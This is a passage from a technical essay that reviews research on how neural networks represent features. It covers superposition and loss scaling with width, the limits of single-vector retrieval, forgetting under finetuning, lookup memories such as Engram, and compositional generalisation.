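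Liu and colleagues tested this with 10,240 features and widths $m$ from 8 to 1,024. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing the weight decay, and produced strong superposition by pushing the length of every feature direction towards 1. With strong superposition, the loss fell approximately as $1/m^{0.9}$ to $1/m$ for three quite different distributions of feature frequencies. When a few features were much more common than the rest ($\alpha$ above about 1.5), the loss fell faster than $1/m$.

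Superposition alone doesn't guarantee this rule. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied the same kind of network with 10,000 equally common features, about 50 of them active at once. Narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions but left others out entirely, and their loss depended only weakly on width. Above a critical width, the networks represented every feature and the loss fell approximately as $1/m$.

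With $k$ active features out of $d$, the critical width grows as $k\log(d/k)$, the same expression as for compressed sensing in an earlier section. For 300 active features out of 10 million, this is about 3,100, ignoring a constant factor. Many language models have widths of a few thousand, so they could be above or below the critical width. Unequal feature frequencies raise the critical width further.

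### The fit to language models

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, on four collections of text. They fitted the loss with

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{a}} + L_0$$

where $m$ is the width of the residual stream. The constant $L_0$ is the loss that would remain at infinite width, partly because nobody can predict text perfectly. It could differ for each combination of model family and text, while $C$ and $a$ were the same for all of them. The best exponent was $a = 0.91 \pm 0.04$, close to the predicted value of 1. Doubling the width would therefore remove about 47 percent of the loss that depends on width.

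The models score each possible next token with its own vector. The average squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as $1/m$, although the data were noisy. This is weak evidence for the theory, because random vectors would show the same trend.

A more serious problem is that the wider models also had more layers and more parameters. In the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study scaling, the number of parameters $N$ grew with width approximately as $m^{2.52}$, and the part of the loss that depends on size fell as $N^{-0.35}$. That part of the loss therefore fell approximately as $m^{-0.88}$, which Liu and colleagues count as further support. But any explanation of the usual scaling law would give the same exponent for width in these models, whether or not it involved superposition.

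Depth matters too. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained small language models in 152 configurations, with 12 parameter budgets of up to 50 million. The best depth grew approximately as the budget to the power 0.46. With ten times the parameters, the best model would be about 2.9 times as deep but only about 1.9 times as wide. If width alone determined the loss, the widest and shallowest model would have been best at every budget.

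Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss comes from processing in the layers rather than from representation. They suggest that model designers roughly balance the two, so both parts of the loss would shrink at a similar rate. This is plausible, but it means we can't tell from the fit how much of the improvement comes from less interference.

Redundancy could also produce a loss proportional to $1/m$. If many neurons do the same job with independent errors, averaging their outputs divides the squared error by the number of neurons. Liu and colleagues reply that this explanation applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need. Still, a network could produce the same curve by having features share dimensions or by using its width in nearly the opposite way, with several neurons representing the same feature.

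A stronger test would vary the width of language models at fixed depth, and separately vary the amount of superposition at fixed width. In the small networks, stronger superposition gave a lower loss at the same width. The same result in language models would be much better evidence than another fitted exponent.

Even so, the loss curve is better evidence about locality than the bit count is. If the residual stream gave each feature its own dimension, and features were about as unequal in frequency as tokens, doubling the width should have reduced the loss much less than it did. This is some evidence against a local code in the stream. It is only weak evidence about MLP neurons, because their number usually grows in proportion to the width of the stream.

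### What a single vector can retrieve

Search systems provide a more direct test of how much a fixed-length vector can represent. An embedding model turns each document and each query into a vector, and the system returns the documents whose vectors have the largest dot products with the query's vector. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions the vectors need so that, for every possible set of $k$ documents, some query retrieves exactly that set.

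Let all the vectors have length 1, and require every relevant document to score at least $2\gamma$ higher than every irrelevant one. Any two different sets then need queries at least $2\gamma$ apart, because one query must rank some document clearly above another and the other query must reverse that order. Only a limited number of queries this far apart fit into $m$ dimensions. For $n$ documents, this gives

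$$\binom{n}{k} \leq \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^m$$

With a million documents and $\gamma = 0.1$, retrieving every pair requires at least 12 dimensions, and retrieving every set of 1,000 requires at least 3,296. Without the required margin, about $2k$ dimensions are enough for any number of documents, but the vectors may need unlimited precision.

Training needs more dimensions than the bound suggests. Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly, without a language model, to retrieve every pair of documents. For 100 documents, they needed about 19 dimensions, while the bound is 4. With 45 dimensions, they reached 626 documents. They extrapolated this trend to 250 million documents at 4,096 dimensions, about 90 times the largest number of dimensions they tested. They note that other researchers needed fewer dimensions with a different training objective and no margin.

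To test real embedding models, they built a dataset called LIMIT. Its documents list things that invented people like, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing. Exactly two documents answer each query. The full version has 50,000 documents, and the small version has only the 46 that answer at least one query. The scores show the percentage of relevant documents that each system found among its top results:

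| System | Top 2 of 46 documents | Top 100 of 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Promptriever, 4,096 dimensions | 54.3 | 18.9 |
| GritLM, 4,096 dimensions | 38.4 | 12.9 |
| Gemini Embedding, 3,072 dimensions | 33.7 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3 Embedding, 4,096 dimensions | 19.0 | 4.8 |
| ModernColBERT, many vectors per document | 83.5 | 54.8 |
| BM25, word matching | 97.8 | 93.6 |

A lack of dimensions can't fully explain these poor scores on such simple questions. When Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly, 12 dimensions were enough for all pairs of 46 documents. When they trained an embedding model on the test queries themselves, a version with 32 dimensions placed 98 percent of the relevant documents in its top ten. Training on similar queries about other things hardly helped. The embedding models had enough dimensions to represent the answers, but had not learned to arrange documents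 in a way that worked for new combinations.

BM25 has the advantages and disadvantages of a local code. It effectively gives every word its own dimension, so a query for one word can pick out exactly the documents that contain it. Like Thorpe's local code for coloured shapes, it is flexible but doesn't generalise. When Weller and colleagues replaced the words in the documents with synonyms, BM25's score fell by almost 90 percent, and it did worse than most of the embedding models.

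In a transformer, this limit matters most where all the model's information about a long text has to pass through one token's vector. Normally, attention can use the vectors of all the earlier tokens. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when it processed the 46 documents together with the queries, instead of comparing single vectors for each document and query.

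## What locality implies for adding knowledge and concepts

A trained network eventually has to represent something new, such as a recent event or an unfamiliar combination of concepts. Developers can train its existing weights further or add new ones. Sometimes neither is needed, because the network can combine features it already represents. Overlap between representations affects all three cases, sometimes helping and sometimes doing harm.

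### Penguins, ostriches and a shared weight

Suppose we train a network to output 1 if a bird can swim and −1 if it can't. One neuron activates for penguins, another for ostriches, and a third for any bird. Each active neuron adds its weight to the output, and all the weights start at zero.

Training on penguins raises the "penguin" and "bird" weights to 0.5 each. Ostriches now produce an output of 0.5, because they share the "bird" neuron. Training on ostriches alone must therefore lower their output by 1.5, to the correct value of −1. Gradient descent divides this change equally between the two active neurons, so the weights for "penguin", "bird" and "ostrich" become 0.5, −0.25 and −0.75. This lowers the output for penguins from 1 to 0.25.

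More generally, let $a$ and $b$ be the activation vectors for two inputs. Correcting an error of $e$ on the second input changes the output for the first by

$$e\,\frac{a^\top b}{b^\top b}$$

The same dot product determined how much a ROME edit affected other subjects. Severe damage to what a network has already learned is called catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on sums such as 4 + 1, then sums such as 4 + 2. After a single round of the new sums, it could no longer answer the old ones properly.

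The bird network can represent both facts. Weights of 1, 0 and −1 give the right output for both birds, and gradient descent finds them if training alternates between the two. The network forgets the first fact because the inputs overlap and training on the first bird stops before training on the second begins.

A purely local code would have no "bird" neuron, so learning about ostriches couldn't affect the network's output for penguins. But the network would also have to learn separately that each species lays eggs. With a shared "bird" neuron, training on penguins alone moves the output for ostriches halfway to the right answer.

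### Changing only a few memory slots

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing fewer shared weights reduces forgetting. In a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, they replaced one MLP block with a memory layer, a table of a million slots. Each slot holds two learned vectors, a key and a value. For each token, the layer finds the keys that best match the current activations and outputs a weighted sum of their values.

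The model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, each from a batch of paraphrases. For each fact, the researchers updated only the 500 memory slots that the model used heavily for that fact but rarely for ordinary text. They compared this with training all the weights of an ordinary model, and with LoRA, a popular method that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. They measured forgetting with questions from a different collection, on which scores fell by 89 percent after full training, 71 percent with LoRA and 11 percent with the memory slots. The memory model learned the new facts as well as the other models did.

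The choice of training algorithm explains part of this gap. Lin and colleagues used plain gradient descent for the memory slots and a version of Adam for the other methods, because each learned best that way. When they trained LoRA with plain gradient descent, one run lost only about a third of its score on the old questions, but it also learned fewer new facts. The memory updates still caused less forgetting when every method used Adam, though the size of the advantage depends on the settings.

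A memory layer alone didn't prevent forgetting. When the researchers updated every slot that a new fact used, the model forgot more, probably because some of those slots also help with grammar or general knowledge. Each fact was also spread over many slots. A question and the paraphrases of its fact typically shared 100 to 500 slots, although changing 25 was enough for some facts. A distributed memory can therefore be fairly safe to update, as long as the updates avoid slots that other knowledge depends on.

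Choosing those slots is still difficult. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) added memory layers to an existing 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Again, updating a few slots caused less forgetting than full training. The paper also tested a new rule that chooses slots based on how unexpected their use is. This rule helped with one set of questions but slightly increased forgetting with another.

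### Wider layers, more experts and lookup tables

Widening a layer reduces interference if the activation patterns are close to random. In a layer of width $m$, two random patterns have a typical overlap of $1/\sqrt{m}$, so $n$ updates with errors of about 1 change an old output by about $\sqrt{n/m}$. After 1,000 updates, this change is about 0.49 at a width of 4,096 and 0.25 at 16,384. Real facts share subjects and wording, so their patterns overlap more, and extra width does little to prevent forgetting.

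Extra parameters can still help a model learn more in its original training. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared experts with a lookup memory called Engram. At two layers of the network, Engram uses the last two and the last three tokens to look up learned vectors in large tables. A gate compares the retrieved vectors with the current residual stream and scales them down if they don't fit the context. For example, the tables can supply information about Diana as soon as the model reads "Princess of Wales", which an ordinary model may need several layers to recognise.

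They trained four models on the same 262 billion tokens. All four use 3.8 billion parameters per token.

| | Dense | Experts | Experts and memory | Experts and larger memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters (billions) | 4.1 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 39.5 |
| Loss on new text | 1.768 | 1.634 | 1.622 | 1.610 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |

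Most of the improvement in loss came from adding experts, which raised the probability of the correct token by about 14 percent on a typical token. Replacing some experts with memory added only about 1 percent more. The memory helped more with reasoning than with trivia, which is surprising for a store of facts. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the early layers no longer having to recognise common phrases. In support, they found that layer 5 of the model with memory was most similar to about layer 12 of the model without it.

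A lookup table can't replace the experts entirely. In smaller models with a fixed total size, the loss was lowest when the table took up about 20 to 25 percent of the parameters that are idle on any one token. When the table took up much more, the model had too few experts for processing that depends on context.

### Whether the additions work as local stores

When Cheng and colleagues switched off the memory in a trained model, it kept 29 to 44 percent of its scores on factual questions, but 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension. The remaining layers had never trained without the memory, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input. But the input was unfamiliar in both kinds of test, so the difference is good evidence that the model uses the memory mainly for facts.

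Within the table, the code is partly distributed. The model looks up eight rows for each phrase, using a different scrambling rule for each row, and unrelated phrases can share a row. If 100 million phrases used tables of a million rows, about 100 phrases would share each row, but very few pairs of phrases would share more than one of their eight rows. Giving common phrases their own rows may not help much. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) describes a follow-up design that did this and did not reduce the loss with the same number of parameters.

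Editing provides a more direct test of locality. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, changed 2,000 facts in a model with a similar memory. Their method generates several phrasings of each fact and finds one set of row changes that works for all of them, with a penalty on changing rows that other text often uses. The table shows percentages of success:

| Method | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompt | Unrelated facts |
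|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.9 | 63.6 | 43.8 |
| Editing the experts | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| Training memory rows on one phrasing | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

Changing memory rows did little harm to unrelated facts, while changing the experts did much more harm. This suggests that experts store facts less locally, which agrees with the earlier evidence that each expert serves several subjects. But training the rows on one phrasing often failed when the question was worded differently, because the model reads different rows for different words.

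Overlap in the rows the model reads for different prompts can carry an edit over to rephrased questions, but it can also affect unrelated ones. For about 2 percent of the rephrased prompts, the model read none of the rows changed for the relevant fact, and these prompts accounted for half of EngramEdit's failures on rephrased questions. Over 92 percent of the new errors on unrelated questions occurred when the model read a changed row. This figure would be more informative if we also knew how often the model read changed rows on questions it answered correctly.

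*User as Engram* (Li, 2026) used the same kind of memory to store personal facts about 20 invented users. Writing the facts into memory rows raised the loss on unrelated text by 0.00005 bits per byte, while training a separate LoRA for each user raised it by 1.784. The memory result follows largely from the design, since a changed row has no effect unless the text causes the model to look it up. The LoRA result comes from intensive training of a small base model, and LoRA did much less visible damage to larger models already trained to follow instructions.

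Storing the facts locally didn't teach the model to reason about them, so Li trained one adapter on other users' data and shared it across all users. With the rows and the shared adapter, the model answered indirect questions 5.6 times as accurately, on average, as with the separate LoRAs. Overlap helps with a skill that applies to every user, but not with a fact about one user.

### Combining familiar concepts

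A network that represents colours and shapes separately can handle some new combinations without learning anything further. Suppose its vector $z$ for an object is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. Then

$$z_{\text{blue square}} = z_{\text{blue circle}} + z_{\text{red square}} - z_{\text{red circle}}$$

A linear readout that correctly identifies the colour and shape of the three objects on the right can therefore do the same for blue squares, even if none appeared in training. With ten colours and ten shapes, 19 well-chosen objects determine the vectors for all 100. A purely local code can't generalise like this, because each object has its own weights.

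The drawback, as the first section showed, is that a single threshold neuron can't learn an arbitrary exception. To make an exception for blue squares, a network has to compute a new feature for them.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, studied properties with two values each and readouts trained by gradient descent. They proved that if readouts trained on different samples of combinations all succeed on every combination and all give the same probabilities, then the vectors must add up as above, and different properties must change them in perpendicular directions.

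The requirement of identical probabilities is strict, so a real network could generalise fairly well without meeting it. But a simpler bound holds even without that requirement. If linear readouts must work for every combination of $k$ properties, the layer needs at least $k$ dimensions, however many values each property has. This matches Olah's limit on freely combining features, which superposition exceeds only when features are sparse.

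Uselis and colleagues then tested pretrained image models. They trained linear probes on 10 percent of the combinations in three sets of images and tested them on unseen combinations. A sum of separate vectors explained 40 to 60 percent of the variance in the relevant part of the activations, compared with 12 to 42 percent in an untrained network. Models in which the sum explained more of the variance also did better on the unseen combinations.

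So separable directions predict this kind of generalisation, at least in image models. But the result is a correlation, and better training could improve both the structure and the accuracy. It also concerns directions rather than neurons, since rotating the activations would leave the sums and right angles unchanged.

Keeping properties separate can also take training. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) describes networks that had to combine evidence about two hidden variables over time. The study found that the variables started out separate and stayed that way in fully trained networks, but became entangled when only the input and output connections had been trained.

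### One skull, two networks

A network's outputs may reveal little about how well it has organised its features. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) showed this with networks that each draw a single picture. The input is a pixel's position and the output is its colour, so running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture. Any one neuron's activations across all the pixels also form a picture, which makes that neuron's function easy to see.

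One of the networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, while an evolutionary algorithm changed the underlying networks. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. The two pictures looked identical.

The neurons differed between the two networks. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and changing single weights could open the mouth or make one eye wink. In the trained network, most neurons showed irregular patches, symmetry appeared only at the output, and changing a weight distorted the skull. Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network represents one regularity in several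 disconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other.

A rotated code could also make neurons look disorganised, as in the two-neuron example in the first section. To test this, the researchers examined combinations of neurons and changed the weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, so rotation is probably not the explanation.

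The experiment proves that identical outputs can come from very different internal structures, but it is weaker evidence about language models. The trained network saw every pixel of one picture, so it never had to generalise, and its training did little to favour learning the symmetry. The comparison may also favour evolution, because Picbreeder had already reached the target picture through a series of simpler ones. And gradient descent may not be the main cause of the difference in structure. When researchers used the same evolutionary algorithm to reproduce a fixed picture, it produced larger and more complicated networks than the originals.

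For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on inconsistent behaviour as evidence. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. It may have had separate procedures for counting different things. GPT-4 answered correctly for every kind of object, so more data or a larger model fixed the behaviour, but GPT-4 may still have used several procedures.

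Such fracturing could occur even in a network with readable neurons. A model could count animals with one group of neurons and stationery with another, and every neuron in both groups could have an accurate label. Cammarata's evidence that most neurons have one main function therefore doesn't show whether each concept has one main representation.

Recent work suggests that better training can produce more regular structure. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures and reported promising internal representations. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) kept gradient descent but added a second network that learns to reconstruct the first one's activations. The first network was trained both to do its task and to make this reconstruction easier, which favours simple, regular patterns. The neurons in the picture-drawing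 networks became visibly more regular.

They also tried the method on a small transformer that learned division modulo 97. Such models often memorise their training problems long before they can solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. In one ordinary run, the model fitted its training problems within 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve the rest. Models with the added network typically needed about a twelfth as many steps as ordinary ones, not counting the work of training the added network. The transformer's architecture was the same in both cases, so a lack of capacity can't explain the ordinary model's delay.

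### Which limits more room would remove

If a change in data or training removes a failure while the architecture stays the same, the architecture could already represent a solution. Such changes can remove the delay in grokking, and training on the test queries fixed the poor performance of embedding models on LIMIT. Forgetting is mostly this kind of failure too, because a network can often keep its old knowledge if developers mix old examples into the new training. But developers have to repeat more old material as the model learns more, which is why updating only a few slots is attractive.

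Other limits do come from the representation. More training on one phrasing can't make an edited memory row affect the answer to a question if the network never reads that row when processing the question. If there are more properties than the layer has dimensions, training also can't make linear readouts work for every combination of those properties.

If Linsefors is right that MLP neurons don't share features, the number of neurons in each block also limits how many new features it can compute. A block with 16,384 neurons could detect roughly that many, or up to twice as many if the two signs of a gated neuron serve different features. The limit doesn't apply to facts or combinations of features, since many of these can use the same feature. A model at this limit would need more neurons to compute another feature, unless it gave up or broadened an old one.

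The same locality would make adding neurons safer. Developers can start a new neuron with output weights of zero, so that it changes nothing at first, and then train only that neuron. If it activates on few inputs, most of the model's behaviour will stay the same. In a full block whose features are in superposition, adding a feature to the existing neurons would interfere with the features that already use them.

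Lookup tables add capacity with especially little slowdown. Cheng and colleagues attached a table of 100 billion parameters to a model with 8 billion and kept the table in the computer's ordinary memory rather than on the graphics processor. This slowed text generation by less than 3 percent. But the last few tokens alone determine which table entry is used, so the model still needs attention and neurons to detect a concept that depends on a whole paragraph.
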